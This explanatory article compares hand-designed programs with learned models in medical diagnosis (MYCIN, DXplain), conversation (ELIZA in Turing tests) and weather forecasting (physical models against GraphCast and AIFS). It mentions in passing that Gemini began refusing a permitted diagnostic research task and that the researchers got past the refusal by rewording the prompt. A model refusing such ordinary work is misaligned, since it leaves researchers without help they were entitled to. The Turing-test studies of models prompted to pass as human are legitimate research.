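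MYCIN's developers found that its advice did not depend on the precise values of its certainty factors, and that specialists needed only four or five grades of strength. Some of the values came from published statistics, but most were specialists' judgments. A certainty factor works roughly like a weight in the learned spam filter, except that a person chose it.

### MYCIN against the specialists

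MYCIN's makers' first evaluation was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) hid this from the judges in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The people had no time limit and could use any reference book. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, put the ten prescriptions for each case in a standard format and shuffled them.

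Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription, without knowing that a computer had written some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to his or her own choice or thought it was a reasonable alternative.

| Who chose the drugs | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism, out of 10 |
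|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Trainee specialist | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| The doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Hospital resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. With ten cases, this suggests that MYCIN was as good as the specialists, but is weak evidence that it was better. Scores were low for everyone because the judges disagreed so much with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin alone, while the other four judges wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN down.

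The doctors who treated the patients also never missed a treatable organism, partly because they gave more drugs than MYCIN did. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. The test covered only the choice of drugs, which is one part of a doctor's work, and someone had already examined the patients and written up the findings. Within those limits, a hand-designed program matched specialists in the 1970s.

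### Why hospitals never used it

MYCIN's developers had planned to try it on the wards but never did, and they stopped work on its infectious disease rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book, gives several reasons. MYCIN ran only on the kind of expensive computer that research laboratories had, and it covered a narrow set of infections. Most doctors would rather have phoned a colleague than use it. They had to type answers to dozens of questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the same building, and they couldn't enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it.

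The makers also had trouble getting funding. Agencies that paid for medical work wanted a finished product, and no single agency would pay for both the medicine and the computer science. The makers admitted that they had naively believed in the "better mousetrap" theory, that a good enough program would come into use on its own. Their next major medical program, ONCOCIN, let doctors enter data on a flow sheet. In a later experiment with ONCOCIN, the doctor proposed a plan, and the program interrupted only if it calculated that the plan was significantly worse than its own.

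### DXplain and its lists

DXplain has lasted much longer. Computer scientists at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston developed it in 1984, and the hospital still maintains it, now as a web service. It covers far more of medicine than MYCIN did, with profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and a vocabulary of more than 6,100 findings, such as symptoms, signs and test results. Hundreds of thousands of data points relate the findings to the diseases.

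A doctor enters a patient's findings, and DXplain produces a ranked list of diseases that could explain them, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. A finding that fits a disease moves it up the list, and one that doesn't fit can move it down. The ranking also depends on how common each disease is. If the patient has only a fever, chills and anaemia, which fit many diseases, DXplain favours the common ones. The method resembles a probability calculation but isn't strictly one. Clicking on a disease shows the findings that support it and other findings that would strengthen the case.

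### DXplain against two language models

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the expert system DXplain with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5. The study used 36 difficult cases that three academic medical centres had written up from real patients more than 20 years earlier. Definitive tests, later follow-up or an autopsy had established each diagnosis. As far as the researchers could tell, the cases had never been published, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The DXplain team had not used them to build its system either.

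The researchers gave the language models the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. Halfway through, Gemini began replying that it was only a language model and could not respond. The researchers changed the first sentence of the request, and Gemini produced lists again.

DXplain can't read a case description, so people had to convert each case into findings it could accept. Six physicians from outside the DXplain team read the cases, with three assigned to each. They marked every finding and, separately, those they thought relevant to the diagnosis. Two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, kept the findings that at least two of the three physicians had marked and matched them to DXplain's vocabulary. Exact laboratory values became entries such as "high" or "normal". All the systems were tested on the cases both with and without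 laboratory results.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | DXplain, all findings | DXplain, relevant findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without laboratory results** | | | | |
| Correct diagnosis in the top 25 | 15 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Correct diagnosis in the top 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ranking score | 63 | 62 | 79 | 77 |
| **With laboratory results** | | | | |
| Correct diagnosis in the top 25 | 23 of 36 | 21 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 36 |
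| Correct diagnosis in the top 5 | 13 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Ranking score | 91 | 85 | 105 | 95 |

The ranking score gives five points for a correct diagnosis in places 1 to 5, four points for places 6 to 10, and so on down to one point for places 21 to 25. When given all the findings, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis more often than either model and generally ranked it higher, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference, DXplain's 20 cases against Gemini's 14, had a p-value of 0.08, which means that a gap at least that large would turn up about 8 times in 100 if the two systems were equally good. The hospital group, Mass General Brigham, nevertheless announced in the heading of its press release that traditional systems "outperform" generative AI.

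The study came from the institution that built DXplain, and some of its authors are on the DXplain team. They disclosed this and hid the diagnoses from the people entering the data. But their main comparison also gave DXplain more help than it usually gets. Doctors today enter the findings they consider relevant, and with those findings and the laboratory results, DXplain and GPT-4 tied at 23 cases. Even those entries came from three physicians supported by two DXplain experts. In a sample of cases, half of the findings marked as relevant were each marked by only one of the three physicians, so an ordinary user's results may depend a good deal on who enters the findings.

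The language models' scores are not very stable either. Feldman and colleagues report that Rutledge gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases, and that it listed the right diagnosis among its first six suggestions in 22 of them (61 per cent). The ranking scores in their own test imply that GPT-4 listed it among the first ten in at most 18 cases. They see the two studies as consistent, because in their test GPT-4 included the diagnosis somewhere in its 25 suggestions in 64 per cent of cases. But a list of 25 is a strange thing to ask for, and a different request may have brought the right answer nearer the top.

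The systems also missed different cases. Across all versions of the test, DXplain found the diagnosis at least once in 27 of the 36 cases, and at least one of the two language models found it in six of the nine that DXplain missed, for a combined total of 33. The team could identify why DXplain missed cases. For example, it missed a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, because the patient had been in pain for three weeks and DXplain's data weighted such a long illness too heavily against that diagnosis.

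The researchers tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 in March 2024. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with one of them. The study is good evidence that a hand-designed system could compete with the language models of early 2024, but weak evidence about those of 2026.

### Newer models against doctors

Studies with somewhat newer models more often compare them with doctors. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared seven models with 22 gastroenterologists on 67 hard cases with digestive symptoms. The suggestions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, included a useful diagnosis in 76.1 per cent of cases. Those of the gastroenterologists, who used search engines and other traditional resources, did so in 45.5 per cent. The gap is statistically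 significant and far bigger than any in the DXplain study.

The gap was smaller in *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* of emergency patients, which reviewed past internal medicine cases. Five models scored between 82.5 and 90 per cent for the main diagnosis, compared with 77.5 per cent for what were apparently the emergency physicians' judgments. Three of the five models did significantly better than that.

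Language models diagnose much more accurately when they have more information about the patient. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* gave several models information about 104 difficult cases in stages. With the patient's account and a physical examination, the best model got the main diagnosis right 42.2 per cent of the time. With basic laboratory results and scans added, the best figure rose to 55.9 per cent. Accuracy rose again in the third stage, which added advanced tests such as biopsies. However, the models did not have to choose any of these tests, and choosing them is a large part of diagnosis.

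A study published in April 2026 tested 21 language models on clinical reasoning. Mass General Brigham reported that all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time, but that they often failed to produce a good list of possible diagnoses to test or to work through the investigation. The researchers scored each model on five kinds of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. They combined the results into the area of a five-sided figure, so a model that is strong on final diagnosis but weak elsewhere gets a lower score (HealthDay, 2026).

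The two findings are consistent if naming the final diagnosis is easier than listing the possible ones at the start. By the end of a written case, the text usually includes the decisive scan or blood test. At the beginning, the doctor might know only that the patient is tired and has a stomach ache, and may never test for a disease that isn't on the list.

Another weakness of published cases is that a language model may have been trained on some of them. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (Bridges, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared ChatGPT-4 with Isabel Pro, another diagnostic support program, on 201 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The DXplain study largely avoids this problem by using unpublished cases, which makes it more useful than its small size suggests.

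### From written cases to patients

A written case has a known answer, and an editor or researcher has usually picked it because it is difficult. Most patients in a clinic, by contrast, have something ordinary, and a program that is good at rare diseases can do harm there by raising too many alarms. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 patients with a headache have a dangerous cause. A program that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 will produce about 50 false alarms, roughly five in six of all its alarms. Each false alarm could lead to a scan, a bill and a frightened patient.

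In their review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) argue that high accuracy on past cases does not establish that a system is useful. They want trials that follow new patients and measure whether care improves.

Feldman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which DXplain improved the diagnoses of doctors in training and shortened the hospital stays of patients with complex conditions. The 36 cases come from a 1999 experiment in which students and doctors made better diagnoses after consulting one of two older decision support programs, and the students improved most.

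One of the largest tests of language models in real care took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI reported on nearly 40,000 visits. In some of them, clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and alerted them to possible mistakes. The tool stayed in the background unless it detected a problem, a similar approach to the one the MYCIN group had tried with ONCOCIN some four decades earlier. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The study did not show a clear difference in whether patients felt better afterwards, and OpenAI had an interest in a favourable result.

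IBM had much less evidence for Watson for Oncology, a system it sold to hospitals to recommend cancer treatments. It promoted the system heavily after an earlier version of Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to train it. In 2017 the health news site STAT reported that its recommendations were based on those doctors' preferences, although IBM's publicity suggested that it generated its own insights from large amounts of data. In 2018 STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of the recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

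### Breadth, upkeep, input and reasons

Language models have the widest range. MYCIN could consider 120 organisms, and DXplain can suggest only the diseases in its profiles. Although it was not designed for medicine, a language model can discuss almost any disease, summarise a patient's records and draft a letter to a specialist.

Expert systems take more labour to update than language models, but their individual errors are easier to correct. Adding to an expert system is slow, skilled work. MYCIN's makers called the transfer of knowledge from specialists the "critical bottleneck", and they found it best to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. DXplain's team has been adding to its disease profiles for four decades, and the profiles still have gaps. For instance, the profile of one rare blood disorder lacked an abnormal protein that would have helped to identify it. Once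 the team members find such a gap, though, they can correct that one profile. A developer can give a language model new medical knowledge by training it on newer text or connecting it to a search tool, which takes far less labour per disease. But if the model makes an error about one disease, there is no single entry that somebody can correct.

Language models have their clearest advantage in handling free text. MYCIN's makers tried to get it to accept a written description of a patient, but it missed many of the facts. In the DXplain comparison, eight people had to prepare 36 cases for the expert system, while the language models used the text as written. Avoiding that preparation may matter more to a busy doctor than having the correct diagnosis a few places higher on a ranked list.

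Expert systems are better than language models at showing their reasons. MYCIN displayed the rules it had used, and DXplain shows which findings support a disease. These explanations have limits, because a rule may link a clue to an organism without explaining the biology that connects them. When the Stanford group tried to teach with MYCIN's rules, students found them hard to follow for that reason. A language model can write a much fuller explanation, in whatever detail the doctor wants, but it may not match the steps that produced the diagnosis. The model can also invent facts, and it may list different diagnoses if someone enters the same case twice.

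Combining the systems makes sense because they have different strengths. In preliminary work by Feldman and colleagues, a language model reads a patient's notes and picks out the findings for DXplain, which then ranks the diseases. The language model would do the reading and typing that doctors never wanted to do for MYCIN, and DXplain would still give reasons for its ranking that a doctor can check.

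## Conversation: ELIZA and language models in the same Turing test

Unlike a chess game or a diagnosis, a conversation has no winner or correct answer to score. Researchers can instead use the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether the partner is a person or a machine. Since 2023, researchers have given this test to several language models and to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with hand-written rules. Some of the models did no better than ELIZA.

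### How ELIZA replies

In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program that kept a typed conversation going by rearranging the user's own words. He kept its rules in a separate "script" so that people could write new rules without changing the code. The script he used most made ELIZA reply roughly like a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements back into questions.

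One of his examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program reads it from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. "You" is a keyword, so the program tries the patterns stored with it. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, and the pattern splits it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The pattern comes with a template for the reply:

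WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU

The program replaces the 3 with the third part, "hate", and prints "What makes you think I hate you". The template drops the first part and changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you". The program doesn't use the meaning of "hate". If the user had typed "It seems that you gronk me", it would have printed "What makes you think I gronk you".

Other replies were even simpler to produce. When a user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA dropped "Well" because it found no keyword before the comma. It then changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and printed "Your boyfriend made you come here".

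If a sentence contains several keywords, ELIZA bases its reply on the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" can outrank "I", and the program replies "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum gave "everybody" a high rank because people often have one person in mind when they use the word. The largest list he had tried contained about 50 keywords.

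When the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark that would fit almost anything or returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the user's boyfriend making them come here. The program had no rule for "Bullies" and retrieved a stored phrase, although the reply looks insightful.

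### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose.

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. The tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities such as understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

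He also warned that any continuity readers noticed in the sample conversation was "entirely illusionary". Apart from the line about bullies, each reply depended only on the user's last message. A later version kept track of a little context, so it could treat "maybe" as a no after one question and as a yes after another. The replies still got worse quickly if the user stopped acting like a patient.

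### How a language model replies

A language model generates its reply from the whole conversation so far, without the keyword list and templates that ELIZA used. The conversation usually has some instructions at the top, called a prompt. The software uses the network's probabilities to pick the next word or fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

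Suppose the user has typed "It seems that you hate me" and the reply so far is "I don't". With made-up numbers, the network might give "hate" a probability of 0.6, "think" 0.3 and "know" 0.1. The software usually picks the next word at random with these probabilities, so the same message can get different replies. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how predictable the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then rescales these to 0.78 for "hate", 0.20 for "think" and 0.02 for "know".

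Something the user typed ten messages ago can change these probabilities, because it is still part of the input. The prompt can change them too, so a developer who wants a language model to sound like a teenager can ask for that in the prompt. To make ELIZA sound like one, the developer would have to rewrite its templates.

### Two-party tests in 2023 and 2024

In Turing's version of the test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Some writers therefore treat fooling 30 per cent of judges as a pass. A mark of 50 per cent makes more sense, because judges are then doing no better than chance.

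In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, used a simpler version of the test, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. They ran it on a public website and analysed 4,730 games. Judges correctly identified human partners as human in 66 per cent of games. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 6 to 50 per cent of games, depending on the prompt, and ELIZA in 22 per cent. ELIZA did better than every version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and several versions of GPT-4.

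ELIZA's lead over GPT-3.5 was small and could easily have been due to chance, since the best GPT-3.5 set-up scored 20 per cent in 79 games and ELIZA had played 171. Among people judging their first game, the order was reversed. ELIZA scored 15 per cent and the same GPT-3.5 set-up scored 26 per cent, though these figures come from only 39 and 19 games. The website was open to anyone, and some of the human partners pretended to be machines for fun.

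The prompt that worked best for GPT-4 described someone young and a little silly who typed too fast to spell well, was bad at maths and didn't know much. Telling a model to make more spelling mistakes generally raised its score.

Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more controlled test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each judge had one conversation of up to five minutes. Judges judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent.

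ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they had all been guessing, ELIZA would have scored about 50 per cent too. However, the paper's title slightly overstates the result. Real people scored significantly higher than GPT-4, so the judges could tell the two apart to some extent.

GPT-3.5's jump to 50 per cent in 2024 is also odd. It had scored 14 per cent in 2023, in 28 games with an earlier version of the same prompt, while ELIZA scored 22 per cent in both years. The 2024 test used different judges and a newer release of the model, and the experiments don't show which change mattered.

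### The three-party test

Turing's three-party version is harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a person. In earlier three-party tests, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released as a preprint in 2025, reports a much better result for newer models.

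The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. Judges saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with two prompts. In the short one, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. In the longer one, they also told it to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with only the short prompt.

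| Machine | Chosen as the human by students | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three games out of four. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group, but each group played only 60 to 76 games with each of them, too few to show that the two were equally convincing. Across both groups, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 50 of 141 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133. A simple calculation suggests that a gap this large would occur about 3 times in 100 if they were equally good, so GPT-4.5 was probably somewhat better even without the persona.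 GPT-4o and ELIZA scored about the same.

Jones and Bergen later ran the test with 15-minute conversations, in case five minutes had been too short. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 44 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 replaced it. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 3.1 won 56 per cent. ELIZA won 17 per cent. Tripling the time did not help the judges spot the language models, and judges who used chatbots often or knew more about language models did no better than the others.

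### Why a better model can lose

Adding a persona to the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights, so the score can't measure the model's ability alone. It also depends heavily on whether the model behaves the way judges expect a person to behave.

Those expectations have little to do with knowledge. Turing imagined judges asking about chess and arithmetic, but only 12 per cent of the games in the five-minute test included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. Judges most often explained their decisions by pointing to style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. Not knowing something was a fairly reliable sign of a real person. A polite model that answers every question correctly in full sentences is therefore easy to catch, and it has to hide some of what it can do to win.

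One judge took ELIZA for the human because it seemed sarcastic, and another because they thought an AI would not be so rude. In the 2023 test, some judges had thought it was too bad to be a current AI model. This is almost the reverse of the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a machine and treated it like a confidant, whereas these judges expected an AI to be helpful and wordy, and decided that anything so different had to be a person. Some judges may have been gullible or careless, as Jones and Bergen acknowledge. But ELIZA's score of 23 per cent in 2025 partly reflects what people had come to expect of ChatGPT, and judges in 1966 would have had no such expectations.

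A sceptic can argue that GPT-4.5 also won through style, by using slang and lower-case letters. Jones and Bergen agree that style was part of it, but reply that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than a real person, so superficial tricks might make a model lose but could not be enough to make it win. This is not very convincing, because a judge who goes by slang will choose the partner who uses more of it, even if the other one is the real person. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human partners might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

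Judges made this mistake in a three-party test that Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*. The researchers expected the model to fail because it would have been trained on much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games without a time limit, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

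In one game, the judge asked both partners what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The person suggested taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The model's advice was to worry less about what other people think. The judge mistook the model for the human because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person in 23 rounds of questions and were right in only two.

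The Finnish test also showed that at least one newer model could write its own persona when asked. Jones and Bergen had written theirs themselves, and because models scored poorly without it, they concluded that models could not easily work out on their own how to seem human. Segersven and Henttonen instead described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It suggested one that called for incomplete sentences, small hesitations, forgotten details and no lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the person's answer, which removed one possible clue.

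However, 36 games are too few to show that judges did no better than chance, since the results would also be consistent with a true success rate of about two in three. The test also didn't include a simple program like ELIZA to show that the judges could catch a bad imitation. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a group version of the test, in which 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another. People could still be recognised some of the time, though not reliably.

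### When there is something to do

Despite its respectable scores, ELIZA rivals a language model only in brief small talk. Every word it prints comes from its script or from the user's message. In one of Weizenbaum's examples, the user types "My stomach hurts" and the program replies "Tell me about your pains in general". A therapist might well say that, but ELIZA could suggest an ulcer only if the word was in its script or the user had already typed it. GPT-4 listed the correct disease for many of the patients in the DXplain comparison.

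The same limit applies to any request with a right answer. ELIZA has no rule for adding 17 and 25, and if a user asks it to translate a letter, it can only return pieces of the letter with the pronouns changed. The therapist's role hid this limit because, as Weizenbaum pointed out, a program in that role doesn't need to store any information about the real world.

People could have written rules for questions about ulcers or sums, and other hand-designed programs, such as MYCIN and Deep Blue, did far harder things than ELIZA. ELIZA was not the best hand-written chatbot either. Programmers entered many others in the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test contest that ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize. Jones and Bergen tested none of those, so their results compare language models with a very simple program, not with the best that hand-written rules could do. Still, a programmer has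 to foresee each new kind of request and write rules for it, whereas GPT-4.5 can chat like a bored teenager or translate a letter with the same weights and a different prompt.

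## Weather forecasting: physical equations against learned models

Researchers can check a weather forecast within days, and both hand-designed and learned systems now forecast the same weather every day. The hand-designed systems are physical models, which calculate the weather from the laws of motion and heat. Learned models caught up with the best physical model in about 2022 and now have lower average errors. Researchers still disagree about which kind is better at forecasting record-breaking weather.

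### Forecasting by equations

Meteorologists call the physical method numerical weather prediction. A computer divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for each cell. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), funded by European states, runs a physical model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, is the usual standard of comparison. HRES uses cells about 9 km wide and 137 vertical levels, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026).

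The model uses equations to work out how each cell will change over a few minutes. A much simplified equation for the wind carrying heat along a row of cells is:

new temperature = old temperature − (wind speed × time step / cell width) × (old temperature − temperature upwind)

Suppose a cell is at 20°C, the next cell upwind is at 18°C, and the wind blows at 10 metres a second. In 450 seconds the air moves 4,500 metres, half the width of a 9 km cell, so the cell cools by half the two-degree difference, to 19°C. Other terms in the equations account for sunlight, the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, and the cooling of air as it rises and expands. The computer does this calculation for every cell, then starts each new step from the results of the last until it reaches the end of the forecast.

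Small gusts and many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the equations can't follow them individually. Modellers write approximate formulas for their combined effect, such as how much rain a cell at a given temperature and humidity will produce. They tune some of the numbers in these formulas to match real weather, so a physical model is partly fitted to data. But they can still say what each term represents, such as friction with the ground or the evaporation of raindrops.

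A forecast also needs a starting state, but measurements from weather stations, satellites and aircraft leave gaps. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the Centre fills these gaps by combining the observations with a recent short forecast. If that forecast gives 14°C for a town where a thermometer reads 16°C, and the two are equally reliable, the best estimate is 15°C. ECMWF does something similar for the whole atmosphere at once and calls the result the analysis.

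People improve a physical model by changing particular parts of it. In November 2024, ECMWF changed how it uses temperature readings from near the ground to calculate the analysis, and how it represents uncertainty in the approximate formulas. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the whole upgrade reduced the number of large errors in forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground by about 10 per cent outside the tropics in the northern hemisphere. The next upgrade introduced a new model of the ocean and sea ice (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*). Faster computers also help, because they allow smaller cells.

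### GraphCast

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presented a learned model from Google DeepMind that contains no equations of motion or heat. Its input is the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, with 227 values at each of about a million points on the globe. The network predicts how these values will change over the next six hours. The program then feeds the prediction back in as the latest state, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast.

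The network first transfers the data to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. The mesh has links between neighbouring points and between points far apart. In each of 16 layers, the network updates the numbers at every point using those at the points linked to it. It then converts the result back to the original grid. The network has 36.7 million parameters, none of which has a label such as "friction".

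Lam and colleagues trained the network on about 57,000 weather states from 1979 to 2017, spaced six hours apart. Training adjusted the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted weather and the weather that followed. At first the network predicted one six-hour step at a time. The researchers gradually increased this to 12 steps, or three days, which improved its longer forecasts.

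Those past states come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of weather that was never fully measured. ECMWF made it by combining old observations with forecasts from a 2016 version of its physical model. GraphCast therefore learned partly from a hand-designed program, as the first Stockfish network did. Learned models have usually depended on physical ones for their daily forecasts too. *AIFS* (2024), a paper on ECMWF's own learned system, noted that such models took their starting state from a physical system's analysis.

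### Lower errors on average

Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the root mean square error. They square each error, average the squares and take the square root, so large errors count for more. Errors of 1°, 1° and 4° give 2.4°, compared with a plain average of 2°.

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on the weather of 2018, which was not in the training data. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead. Its errors were roughly 7 to 14 per cent lower for one standard measure of the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up. Most of the combinations where it did worse were in the stratosphere, far above everyday weather. With the two highest levels excluded, it was significantly better on 99.7 per cent of combinations.

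This way of scoring rewards hedging. Suppose tomorrow has an equal chance of reaching 30°C or 40°C. A forecast of 35°C will be wrong by 5°C, a squared error of 25. A forecast of 40°C will be right half the time and wrong by 10°C the other half, an average squared error of 50. GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error, so it tends towards forecasts like 35°C, and its maps get blurrier the further ahead it predicts. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so its maps don't blur. To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's lead, Lam and colleagues blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount gave the lowest error. GraphCast still did better on 88.0 per cent of the combinations, so hedging explains little of its lead.

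ECMWF has run its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), every day since 25 February 2025. The Centre trained it on ERA5 and then on more recent analyses of its own, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of models during the South Asian monsoon. In July 2025 the Centre added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely weather. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 per cent over physical models for measures such as surface temperature. Haiden and Chevallier report that errors were typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than the IFS's for forecasts several days ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10 per cent, so a learned forecast was about as good as a physical one made half a day to a day later.

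The second version of AIFS, which ECMWF introduced in May 2026, also forecasts waves and snow cover, and it did better than the upgraded IFS at both in ECMWF's tests. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that AIFS's error in forecasting wave height several days ahead was about 10 per cent lower than the physical wave model's. The test used buoy and satellite measurements, so the result doesn't depend only on reconstructed weather.

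### What a forecast costs

Learned models also take much less time and energy to run. HRES takes around an hour on a supercomputer to produce a ten-day forecast, while GraphCast takes less than a minute on one of Google's specialised chips. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for renewable energy in the Alps, reports that AIFS takes a few minutes and is about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional systems.

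Part of the gap arises because HRES works with more than 20 times as many grid points as GraphCast. The figures also leave out training, which took about four weeks on 32 chips for GraphCast, though each version is trained only once. The analysis has to be prepared every day, and AIFS needs it as much as the IFS does. ECMWF also has to upgrade the two systems together, and it trained the latest AIFS ensemble on data from the new IFS. It is now testing another learned system that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis.

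### Weather outside the training data

One might expect a learned model to do badly on weather more extreme than anything in its training data, because training fits its parameters to past weather and doesn't test them beyond that range. In a physical model, the equation for wind carrying heat works the same way whether the air upwind is at 25°C or a record 45°C. The model's approximate formulas may become less reliable in extreme conditions, but its physical equations still hold.

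Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land, although a single heatwave could set records in many neighbouring grid cells.

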